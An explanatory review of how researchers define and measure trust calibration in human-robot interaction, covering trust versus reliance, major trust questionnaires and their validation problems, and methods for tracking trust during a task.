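# Measuring trust calibration in human-robot interaction

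## What does it mean for trust in a robot to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a robot and how reliably the robot does its job. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Muir's 1987 model of how people come to trust computerised decision aids. Researchers in human-robot interaction adopted the idea in the 2000s.

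### Trust, reliance and reliability

Suppose a warehouse robot picks items out of a tote and puts them in boxes. A worker nearby can leave the robot alone, or stop it and pack the item by hand. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a similar real arrangement, in which Amazon's tactile picking robot calls on workers to take over the items it cannot handle.

Trust is the worker's opinion of the robot. Reliance is an action, such as letting the robot carry on with a pick. Reliability is the share of its picks that the robot gets right. Researchers can observe reliance and count successful picks, but they can't observe trust directly, so they mostly have to ask about it, usually with a questionnaire.

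Most of this research starts from the definition of trust in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew far more on autopilots, ship navigation and process control than on robots. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning that they could lose something. A worker who has to meet a packing quota is vulnerable in this sense, because the worker depends on the robot and can lose by its mistakes. A visitor watching through a window has no such stake, so under this definition the visitor's view of the robot is hardly trust at all.

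Calling trust an attitude also separates it from action. Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so Lee and See conclude, in an often-repeated point, that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and an operator who is very confident in their own skill may prefer to do the job by hand.

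Other definitions place trust elsewhere on the chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition of its day. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, quote a definition beginning "the reliance by an agent", which is still prevalent in human-robot interaction. If trust is defined as reliance, there is no word left for the attitude of a worker who thinks well of the robot but stops it anyway.

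Wacquez and colleagues also describe a more basic objection from sociology. Trust between people is mutual, and the trusted person could betray it. A robot can disappoint a worker by dropping a box, but it cannot betray anyone, so a sociologist might say that people only rely on robots and never trust them. This seems to be a reason to change the label more than the method, because Lee and See's definition requires an expectation about outcomes and something at stake, and the warehouse worker has both.

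Reliability is the rate of success at a stated task under stated conditions, so someone first has to decide what counts as success. *Stow* (2025) describes a robot that packs items into fabric shelving in a large e-commerce warehouse, and sorts 100,000 of its attempts into four outcomes: the item went in undamaged, the item stayed safely in the gripper for another try, something fell on the floor, or something got damaged. A manager who counts items per hour would call the second outcome a failure, while a worker who only cares about having to step in might not. The outcomes also differ in their consequences. For a picking robot, *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) notes that a miss which leaves the item in the tote matters little because the robot can try again, whereas a dropped item may need a person to remove it and a damaged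 one needs replacing.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-matched trust by three properties. The first is calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They graph it with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and most later authors call undertrust.

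Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. With poor resolution, a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at 60% or 90% of its grasps. If this user always expects a success rate of about 75%, whatever the robot's actual rate, they will look perfectly calibrated by coincidence when the robot succeeds at 75% of its grasps. To detect the problem, a researcher has to vary the robot's reliability, or compare robots that differ in it, and measure how much trust changes. The size of that change is trust sensitivity.

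Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the parts. Suppose that half of the picking robot's items are rigid boxes, which it picks successfully 96% of the time, and half are floppy bags, which it picks successfully 64% of the time. Its overall success rate is 80%. A worker who expects 80% on every item is right about the overall rate but trusts the robot too little with boxes and too much with bags. The stowing robot in *Stow* showed a real difference of this kind. It succeeded more often when it placed items into free space than when it had to sweep other items aside first.

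People can trust some parts of an automated system more than others when they can tell the parts apart. Lee and See cite experiments from the 1990s in which a fault in one automatic process controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People may find it harder to make such distinctions with a robot, because they see a single body. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that users who see a robot grasp objects reliably may assume that it will also hand them over safely.

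Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows the machine's capability as it rises and falls, rather than reflecting only the long-run average. If the picking robot's suction cup wears out over a week, the worker's trust should drop during that week. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that trust can easily rise instead, because hardware wears while uneventful use builds confidence. With robots that run on learned software, the mismatch can also go the other way, when an update improves the robot but the user's opinion of it hasn't changed since the first day's training.

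### Overtrust, undertrust, misuse and disuse

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, illustrate the two errors of calibration with a robot in a factory or warehouse. A worker who believes the robot will detect people and avoid hitting them, when it has no such feature, overtrusts it, which may lead to an injury. If the robot does have the feature but a worker doubts it, the worker undertrusts the robot and stays unnecessarily far away, which probably hurts nobody but slows the work.

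Misuse and disuse are the corresponding errors in behaviour. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance and disuse as neglect or underuse. Lee and See adopted both terms and illustrated them with real cases, none of which involved a robot. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

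Overtrust is distinct from misuse, and undertrust from disuse, though recent papers often tie them closely together. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), for example, states that undertrust leads operators to underuse capable systems and that overtrust results in inappropriate reliance. This is reasonable as a tendency, but it is a causal claim that can fail in a given case. A worker with three other stations to mind may let a bad robot run without trusting it. That is misuse without overtrust, and training that lowered the worker's trust would not fix it. Parasuraman and Riley listed workload and risk alongside trust among the influences on whether people use automation.

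### Two pairs under one name

For Lee and See, trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Many authors instead ask whether people's reliance on the robot matches what it can do, sometimes without noting the difference.

The ambiguity dates back to at least 1994. Mehrotra and colleagues report that a study that year by Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability. The study used a computerised expert system, not a robot. Information about the system helped to calibrate people's confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so whether the information improved "calibration" depends on which of the two is measured.

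Some of the definitions of appropriate trust that Mehrotra and colleagues collected for their review of 65 papers compare what people believe about a system with how well it performs. Others are based on how often people followed the system when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. One definition does both in consecutive sentences. Recent robotics writing also switches between trust and reliance. The introduction to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes reliance as "dynamically calibrated" and discusses the benefits of calibrated trust in the next sentence. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, explicitly includes both, defining calibration as whether trust judgments and reliance behaviour both track actual capability.

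The way researchers measure trust and reliance adds to the confusion between them. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way. In their example, some studies link the number of times a user agrees with an AI system's prediction and follows it to trust calibration, while others link it to appropriate reliance. In the warehouse, this would be like counting how often the worker leaves the robot alone and publishing the count as evidence about trust in one journal and about reliance in another, even though it is direct evidence only about reliance.

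Benk and Sokol argue a position on AI decision aids rather than survey the field, so their remark alone does not establish how common the practice is. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and also found authors using "appropriate reliance" and "appropriate trust" interchangeably. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

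A worker's expectations should match the robot's overall success rate, but the worker's decisions to intervene should match whether each individual attempt would fail. Suppose the robot attempts 100 picks, of which 80 would succeed. A worker who expects it to succeed about 80% of the time has calibrated trust, at least for this mix of items. If the worker leaves the robot alone for 80 picks and stops it for 20, the rates also match, but they don't show whether the worker stopped the right picks. If the 20 stops fell on the 20 bad picks, the worker did perfectly. If they all fell on good picks, the worker interrupted 20 successes and let all 20 failures through.

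For reliance, then, the match has to hold case by case. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" in this sense, to mean that people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, distinguishes knowing a tool's limits from deciding whether to rely on a given output more clearly than most of the robotics literature does. It measures reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. These rates don't account for how bad a needless stop is compared with a dropped box, which also affects the best level of reliance.

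Either pair can be used only if someone can tell whether the machine was right. Benk and Sokol's main complaint is that many decisions people now make with AI have no known correct answer, so there is nothing to calibrate trust against. This is mostly not a problem for a picking robot, because someone can check whether the item is in the box. It is harder to judge whether a robot that keeps a lonely patient company has done the right thing.

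### Why higher trust is neither good nor bad by itself

Suppose a company redesigns the picking robot's display, and the workers' average trust in a survey rises from 60 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Assume for simplicity that points on the scale correspond to percentages of successful picks, which real questionnaires rarely guarantee. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, the redesign brought trust closer to the robot's actual success rate, but if it succeeds 60% of the time, the same increase made accurate trust too high.

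Lee and See turned this into advice for designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Pagliarani and colleagues reach a similar position by separating trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the robot. They argue that engineers should make the robot as trustworthy as they can and match its appearance and behaviour to what it can do, so that people's expectations are accurate.

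Researchers who accept the principle can still overlook reliability. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that people's trust in a technology should generally be moderate to high rather than as high as possible. They propose score ranges for a trust questionnaire, based on surveys about police facial recognition and biometric payment, and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. But they don't compare the scores with a figure for how well either system works. Complete trust is very nearly correct for a robot that fails twice in 100,000 picks, while even moderate trust may be too much for one that fails half the time. Beltrão and colleagues do ask users of the scale to interpret it in context, but users would need the system's success rate to tell whether a given level of trust is right.

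Even when a robot's success rate is known, overestimating it and underestimating it by the same amount need not be equally serious. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a person who overestimates a robot may end up in unexpected physical contact, while a person who underestimates it leaves useful abilities unused. Underestimation is less serious but tends to persist, because a worker who stops the robot at every awkward item never sees it handle one and so has no reason to trust it more.

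## What do trust questionnaires for robots measure?

A trust questionnaire is a list of items, which are statements or questions about a robot. People answer each item with a number, and the researcher usually averages the numbers into a trust score. To assess calibration, the researcher then has to compare that score with how often the robot succeeds. This comparison is hard because many items concern the robot's honesty, its friendliness or the feelings it causes, and few concern its success rate.

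### The main questionnaires

Researchers use the Trust in Automated Systems scale, often called the Jian scale after its first author, more than any other. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described it in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal article followed in 2000. They developed the scale from words, without using a physical robot. According to Razin and Feigh's (2023) review of 62 trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Jian's team cut 176 words down to 30 and grouped them by similarity of meaning, using the judgments of only 30 students.

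The finished scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". To get one score, a researcher reverses the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12.

The step from words to statements is weak. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue hosted at George Mason University, check the paper behind each scale against 13 points, such as whether it defines what it measures and whether it reports a test of validity. The Jian paper meets six. It does not define trust, and the reviewers add that it does not explain how the words became statements or make clear whether anyone tested the statements. Razin and Feigh also found that Jian's team had grouped the words separately for trust between people and trust in machines,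 but that the published statements follow the groups for people. Those groups put "reliability" with "friendship" and "love", rather than with "security" as the groups for machines do. The team also dropped "competence" and "predictability", which seem like the first things to ask about a picking robot.

Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI specifically for robots, in a 2013 dissertation and a 2016 book chapter. Its 40 items all begin "What % of the time will this robot" and continue with phrases such as "function successfully", "have errors" or "tell the truth". People answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researcher reverses the scores on the negative items, then averages all the answers into a percentage. Schaefer started with 172 candidate items and tested 630 people over six rounds, but Razin and Feigh note that only the last 102 people took part in validating the scale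 itself. They also found rather weak statistical links between the items and the components of trust. Researchers often want these links, measured as factor loadings, to be at least 0.7, but no item reached that level and only three passed 0.6.

The scale also has a 14-item short form, but the HRI Scale Database reports finding only 11 of the items in Schaefer's chapter. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) lists all 14, and the three missing items are "function successfully", "malfunction" and "have errors". A researcher who worked from the chapter alone could therefore leave out the items most directly relevant to calibration.

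The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by Malle and Ullman (2021), separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morals. It consists of 16 words and phrases in four groups: reliable (for example "predictable"), capable ("skilled"), sincere ("genuine") and ethical ("principled"). People rate how well each one describes the robot, and each group gets its own score. Separate scores are useful because someone can trust a robot in one way but not the other, and a single average would hide the difference. *Trust*, a survey of 33 robot experiments by Law and Scheutz (2019), gives the example of a companion robot that a nursing home would welcome among its residents but would not allow to sort their pills.

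Malle and Ullman later extended the MDMT to 20 items and added benevolence. The first version meets eight of the database's 13 points and the second only three, mostly because the details of the second version's development are in Ullman's dissertation and not in the paper. The ratings therefore reflect what a paper reports, and not necessarily how well the scale works. Schaefer's chapter, which meets four points, may be rated low for the same reason.

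Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2016) developed a ten-item scale for factories that covers safe cooperation, the reliability of the robot and its gripper, and the robot's motion and pickup speed. Their paper meets 11 of the 13 points, the most of any trust scale in the database, and thoroughly documents how the items relate to one another. But the reviewers found no test of validity in it, so it does not show that the total score measures trust.

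In 12.6% of the 173 experiments that Razin and Feigh examined, researchers measured trust with a single question, such as "Do you trust this robot?"

| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | Sample item | Points met (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" | 6 |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 or 14 | 0% to 100% | "What % of the time will this robot act consistently" | 4 |
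| MDMT, first version | 16 | Rating of how well each word fits | "competent" | 8 |
| Industrial scale | 10 | 1 to 5 in a 2026 adaptation | "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy" | 11 |
| Single question | 1 | Varies | "Do you trust this robot?" | Not rated |

### Percentages and unease

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 pilot study with a physical robot, used shortened and reworded versions of both Schaefer's scale and the industrial scale. One item from the Schaefer version was "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", and one from the industrial version was "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy".

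Both items count towards a score that researchers call trust. People answer the first with a percentage, which can be compared directly with the robot's success rate. If a worker answers 90% and the robot succeeds at 80% of its picks, the worker has overestimated its success rate by ten percentage points. Strictly, this item measures perceived reliability, the person's estimate of the success rate, which is one part of trust.

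The second item has no such counterpart, because there is no correct amount of unease for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. The answer therefore can't be too high or too low in the sense that calibration requires. A worker who rates their unease at 4 out of 5 may still have a good reason, such as a fast arm passing close to their face, and the answer could help an engineer choose a speed.

Converting the answers to a common scale doesn't solve this. The pilot study converted the industrial scale's 1-to-5 ratings to scores from 0 to 100 to make the two questionnaires easier to compare. Among people who worked with the plainer of two versions of the robot, the average was 59 on Schaefer's scale and 39 on the industrial scale. If this robot had been 60% reliable, these people would be almost perfectly calibrated by the first score but would badly undertrust the robot by the second.

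Averaging a questionnaire's items can give a misleading measure of calibration, even when every item is a percentage. For example, a warehouse worker who correctly expects a picking robot to succeed 80% of the time might answer 80% on most items of Schaefer's short form and 20% on the negative ones. But the robot cannot talk, so the worker answers 0% for "provide feedback", "provide appropriate information" and "communicate with people". Once the negative items are reversed, 11 items score 80 and three score zero, for an average of 63%. This looks like 17 points of undertrust, although the worker's expectation is exactly right. For measuring calibration, the answer to "function successfully" is more useful alone than as part of the average.

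Trust scores can also rise for reasons other than success at the task. In the pilot, people solved puzzles with a small talking robot that either just answered questions or also offered encouragement and help. Among the 24 people whose conversations with it worked, the encouraging version scored 77 on Schaefer's scale against 59 for the plain one, and 67 against 39 on the industrial scale. Puzzle accuracy was 66% against 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in more of its turns (84% against 68%), so people may have been responding to real help, and the higher scores don't necessarily show overtrust. The sample was also small, and adding back five sessions in which speech recognition had failed shrank the estimated advantage to about seven points on each scale, with zero within the range of uncertainty.

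### Internal consistency

Papers usually justify a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely people's answers to the different items correlate. Psychologists call this the reliability of the scale, which is unrelated to the reliability of the robot.

One way to understand alpha is to split the items into two halves, score each half, and see how well the two scores agree across people. Alpha is the average result over all possible splits. In its standardised form it depends on only two quantities, the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

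α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Razin and Feigh suggest a minimum alpha of 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. But alpha rises with the number of items, even if they are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, a 12-item scale has an alpha of 0.84 and a 40-item scale has an alpha of 0.94. Similar wording also raises alpha, and so does some people's habit of agreeing with everything. Razin and Feigh therefore treat an alpha above 0.90 or 0.95 as a sign that items repeat each other. The nine industrial items in the 2026 pilot had an alpha of 0.95, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.7, above the upper limit of 0.5 that Razin and Feigh recommend.

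A more basic limitation of Cronbach's alpha is that it only compares the items with one another. Suppose a researcher asks whether a robot is friendly, pleasant, likeable and nice, and calls the total "trust". People who like the robot will agree with all four items and people who dislike it will disagree with all four, so alpha will be high even though the scale measures liking. To show that a scale measures trust, the researcher needs evidence from outside it, for example that scores fall when the robot starts failing, or that people can like a robot and still score low.

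Many trust questionnaires have not been fully tested for internal consistency and validity. Of the 62 questionnaires in Razin and Feigh's review, 24% had no analysis of either, and another 24% had only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as one quantity had at least some analysis of both, compared with 54% of those that divide trust into several components.

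Alpha also assumes that all the items reflect a single quantity, which is disputed for the Jian scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, not robots, and rated their trust. The answers fitted two quantities, trust and distrust, better than one, and the researchers argue for measuring both. Razin and Feigh are more cautious, since negatively worded items tend to cluster in any questionnaire because of their wording. The split could therefore reflect how people read negative sentences more than how they feel about machines. Either way, reporting only the overall mean of the 12 items loses information, and researchers can report the positive and negative items separately without collecting more data.

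### Do the items make sense for a robot?

"The robot is principled" is an odd questionnaire item for a robot that puts boxes on shelves. To test whether people think such items apply to robots, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues added two options to the usual answers: "Non-applicable to robots in general" and "Non-applicable to this robot".

In their first study, 78 people read online about a robot that guides them through an office building, takes a wrong turn on the way, and then beckons them away from an exit sign during a fire. Each person completed one questionnaire. Those given the sincere and ethical words from an early version of the MDMT marked an average of 34.3% of them as not applicable to robots in general. The figure was 6.7% for its capable and reliable words and zero for Schaefer's short form. However, people marked 14.7% of Schaefer's items as not applicable to this particular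 robot. "Provide appropriate information" and "communicate with people" were among the items marked most often, as one would expect for the warehouse robot too.

People who did rate the moral words had to decide what the words could mean for a robot. Some reasoned that a robot cannot lie and rated it as very honest, while others reasoned that it has no feelings and gave it a low rating. The two groups may have held the same view of the robot even though their scores were at opposite ends of the scale.

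A second online study, with 126 people, compared the fire scenario with a story about a humanoid robot that promises not to sabotage the reader in a computer game, sabotages them anyway, and then apologises. In the fire scenario, people marked 19.4% of the sincere and ethical items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 4.0% in the game. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the moral items, because people readily apply them to some robots, and offer the "non-applicable" answers alongside them.

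The second study also tested the effect of making people rate every item, as most experiments do. Average scores did not differ significantly between people who had the extra answer options and people who didn't, though a small difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 30. Items that many people found inapplicable received more "neither disagree nor agree" responses and, on Schaefer's scale, more answers of 0%. A researcher would normally read the neutral response as moderate trust and 0% as no trust, when the person may only have meant that the question made no sense.

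Questionnaire items can also change the attitude they are supposed to measure. Razin and Feigh warn that asking people about deception can make them suspicious of a robot whose motives they had never questioned. The first item on the Jian scale, as the database lists it, is "The system is deceptive".

### Positive bias and altered wording

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original Jian scale skews people's answers toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could affect a large literature.

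If two groups rate two robots on the same form and the skew is about equal for both, the difference between the groups is still meaningful, but the absolute scores are distorted. A mean slightly above the midpoint of 4 could come from people who have no particular trust in the robot, so reading it as "moderate trust" may describe the effect of the form more than people's attitudes. Calibration depends on the absolute level of trust, so measurements of it are especially vulnerable to this bias.

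Other researchers alter the scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues point out that robot studies often replace "the system" with "the robot", and that some use five answer options where the original has seven. The 2026 pilot went much further. It kept nine items from the industrial scale and 12 from Schaefer's, rewrote them to suit a conversation, and had people answer Schaefer's items with a slider.

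Some of these changes are sensible, such as replacing "the system" with "the robot arm" when factory workers are rating a robot arm. But earlier validation applies to the earlier wording, and a high alpha for the new version does not replace it. Razin and Feigh report that the Jian scale's alpha generally stays above 0.85 even when researchers change the number of items dramatically, so alpha does not reliably show whether a change has damaged the scale.

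### Long questionnaires and single questions

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared the 12-item Jian scale, the 16-item MDMT and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found them equally sensitive to changes in trust. The study recommends the single question where a long questionnaire is impractical, as long as the events that damage trust are distinct.

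That condition matters because, after an obvious blunder, people will rate the robot lower on almost any question, including questions about its integrity. The result may mean that all three instruments partly measure a general impression of the robot as good or bad. It does not show that one question would detect a decline from 90% to 85% of picks, and it can't show whether trust fell by the right amount.

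Razin and Feigh recommend at least three questions where possible, and more when the expected change is small. A single answer is noisy and doesn't show why trust is low, but a single question is quick enough to repeat during a task. For calibration, the content of the questions matters more than their number. A single question such as "How many of the next ten picks will succeed?" has a right answer, unlike any of the 12 statements in the Jian scale.

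### What researchers use now

Recent reviews do not show the field settling on one questionnaire. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 articles on trust in robots published between 2014 and 2024. Seven had no measure of their own to classify, mostly because they were reviews themselves. Of the other 27, nine used questions that researchers had written for their own studies, eight combined several methods, seven used a validated scale and three relied on self-reports such as interviews. The validated scales included one for trust in computers, one for trust between people, and Schaefer's. Ten of the 34 articles contained no definition of trust.

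The sample is small, but its results agree with those from Razin and Feigh's larger, older sample, which ran to June 2021. About a third of the experiments in that sample used a custom questionnaire, often with parts borrowed from other questionnaires. The Jian scale was the most common established questionnaire, used in 21.7% of the experiments. Many papers cite Schaefer's scale, but only 0.6% of the experiments used it.

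*Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of AI and robots published between 2023 and 2026. For each study, Akyurt recorded which scale the researchers used, whether they kept all its items and whether they reworded any. Akyurt sorted the 263 items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Only performance corresponds obviously to a robot's success rate. A study that measured benevolence with a well-validated, unaltered scale would still have no score to compare with how often the robot fails at its task.

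### What a mean of 5.2 out of 7 can say

Suppose warehouse workers rate the picking robot on the Jian scale after a month, and their mean score is 5.2. The robot succeeds at 80% of its picks.

There is no basis for converting 5.2 into a percentage, because no one has shown that a rating of 5 on "I am confident in the system" corresponds to any particular share of successful picks. Dividing 5.2 by 7 gives 74%, while calculating how far it lies between 1 and 7, since the scale starts at 1, gives 70%. Either figure would suggest slight undertrust. But of two workers who both expect the robot to succeed 80% of the time, one might choose 5 because a robot that fails one time in five is a nuisance, and the other might choose 6 because the old robot was worse.

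Workers with different views of the robot could also produce the same mean. Those who see nothing sinister in the robot but doubt its abilities could average 1.4 on the negative statements and 4.2 on the positive ones. Those who are both confident in the robot and wary of it could average about 4 and 6. The first group might need to see the robot succeed more often, and the second might need to know whether it will hit them.

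The score is more useful when compared with a second one. Suppose similar workers use the same form to rate another robot, which succeeds at only 60% of the same kind of picks. Their mean should be lower. A mean of 5.1 would suggest that trust hardly depends on reliability, and a mean of 5.8 would suggest that something else, perhaps a friendlier design, is raising it. If the mean is 4.3, trust is at least lower for the less reliable robot. Even then, the researcher can't tell whether a drop of 0.9 is too large or too small, or whether either group overtrusts its robot. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the workers how many picks out of 100 they expect to succeed.

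## How can trust be tracked while the robot is working?

Suppose the picking robot drops several items early in a shift because its suction cup is loose. An engineer tightens the cup, and the robot works well for the rest of the day. A worker who fills in a trust questionnaire at the end of the shift may honestly give the robot a high score, which wouldn't show that the worker distrusted it all morning.

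The worker's trust may have recovered by the afternoon, or the worker may have tried to sum up the whole day but mostly remembered the end of it. People tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a sequence, which psychologists call the primacy-recency effect. With only one rating, a researcher can't tell these explanations apart or see how far trust fell during the day.

Most studies measure trust only once. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) call this the snapshot view of trust in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, and point out that two people can have the same level of trust at one moment even though their trust has changed in different ways. Researchers can instead collect ratings during the task, or estimate trust from something else they can observe while the robot works.

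### Failures at different times in a run

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, varied when a robot failed. *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. From a distance, people took a physical robot through a slalom course as fast as they could while doing secondary tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they steered and the robot helped prevent collisions. The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at certain points, so that its reliability dropped early, in the middle or late in a run. People completed the Jian scale after each run.

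Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that trust on the survey declined most when the robot became unreliable in the middle or final part of the run. Early failures seemed to matter less. Desai and colleagues also found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, which makes it harder to interpret the score as their opinion of the robot.

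In a second experiment, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, 2013) also asked about trust during the run. At regular intervals, people pressed a button to indicate whether their trust had gone up or down. According to Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans*, 12 people took part, plus 16 more who used a version of the robot that displayed its confidence. Their pay depended on speed, collisions, wrong turns and the secondary tasks, which included answering the trust prompts.

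The button presses showed that early failures reduced trust, but ratings taken after the run hid the loss. Trust also had inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 12 people took part, but the result explains why early failures looked almost harmless in the 2012 surveys.

Lewis and colleagues describe this as confirmation of the primacy-recency bias, but only recency fits well, because primacy would have made early failures weigh heavily in the final rating. A real recovery in trust could also explain part of the pattern, since the robot had worked properly for some time before the run ended. In that case, the final rating accurately measured trust at the end of the run but not across the whole run.

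### The area under the trust curve

To summarise a whole run, researchers can plot the ratings against time and calculate the area under the line. Between two ratings, the area is their average multiplied by the time between them:

area = sum of (earlier rating + later rating) / 2 × minutes between them

Dividing the total by the length of the session gives the average level of trust. Suppose three workers rate the picking robot from 0 to 100 every five minutes:

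| Worker | Start | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min | Area | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Carla | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 1,000 | 50 |

All three finish at 70, so a rating after the task would show no difference between them. The area shows that Ben trusted the robot much less than Ana over the whole session. Ben's four intervals contribute 250, 175, 250 and 325.

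But Ben and Carla have the same area, even though Ben lost trust early and Carla lost it late. If the robot failed in the first five minutes and then worked perfectly, Ben's ratings followed its performance with some delay, while Carla's trust was lowest long after the problem had gone. To see this difference, a researcher has to compare each curve with what the robot was doing at the time.

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, concluded that the average area under the trust curve is a better measure than a rating taken after the experiment. They wanted to measure "trust of entirety", meaning trust across a person's whole experience with a machine, and an average over time suits that purpose almost by definition. A manager who wants to know whether workers will trust the robot tomorrow may care more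 about the last rating.

The way people are asked about their trust limits what the area under a trust curve can show. A button press for "up" or "down" records the direction of a change but not its size or the starting level of trust, so the researcher has to assume both to draw the curve. Such a curve can show that early failures reduced trust, but not that trust ended up too low for the robot's reliability.

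### Falls and recoveries

Later studies have also found large changes that a comparison of first and last ratings would miss. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, they built a wall from foam bricks and asked the robot to fetch the bricks they lacked. Participants repeatedly completed the 14-item version of Schaefer's scale. Average trust was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after the robot succeeded and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6.

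The first and last figures are almost identical, so a researcher who had collected only those would have concluded that trust had not changed. The recovery is odd from the point of view of calibration because people had received only an apology and no new evidence that the robot could do the job. Naderi and colleagues found that most of the recovered trust came from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while answers about competence recovered only partly.

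Trust can also recover while a robot keeps failing. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), which tested robots for physical care, people rated a bathing robot three times. Their ratings fell after it began to make deliberate errors, then returned almost to the starting level although the errors continued. People may have decided that the errors were minor, which would be reasonable, or they may have got used to them. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern in an older experiment that used a simulated pasteurisation plant rather than a robot. Lewis and colleagues report that trust in that experiment reached its lowest point only after six trials with a continuing fault, then gradually rose although nobody had fixed the fault.

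When a machine does improve, people may not return to their earlier behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) tested 89 people with an on-screen adviser, again without a robot. People estimated what share of a display was blue, saw the computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the right answer. The researchers measured how far the second estimate moved towards the recommendation. Someone who first guesses 50%, sees a recommendation of 54% and changes their answer to 52% has moved half the distance, so the weight on the advice is 0.5.

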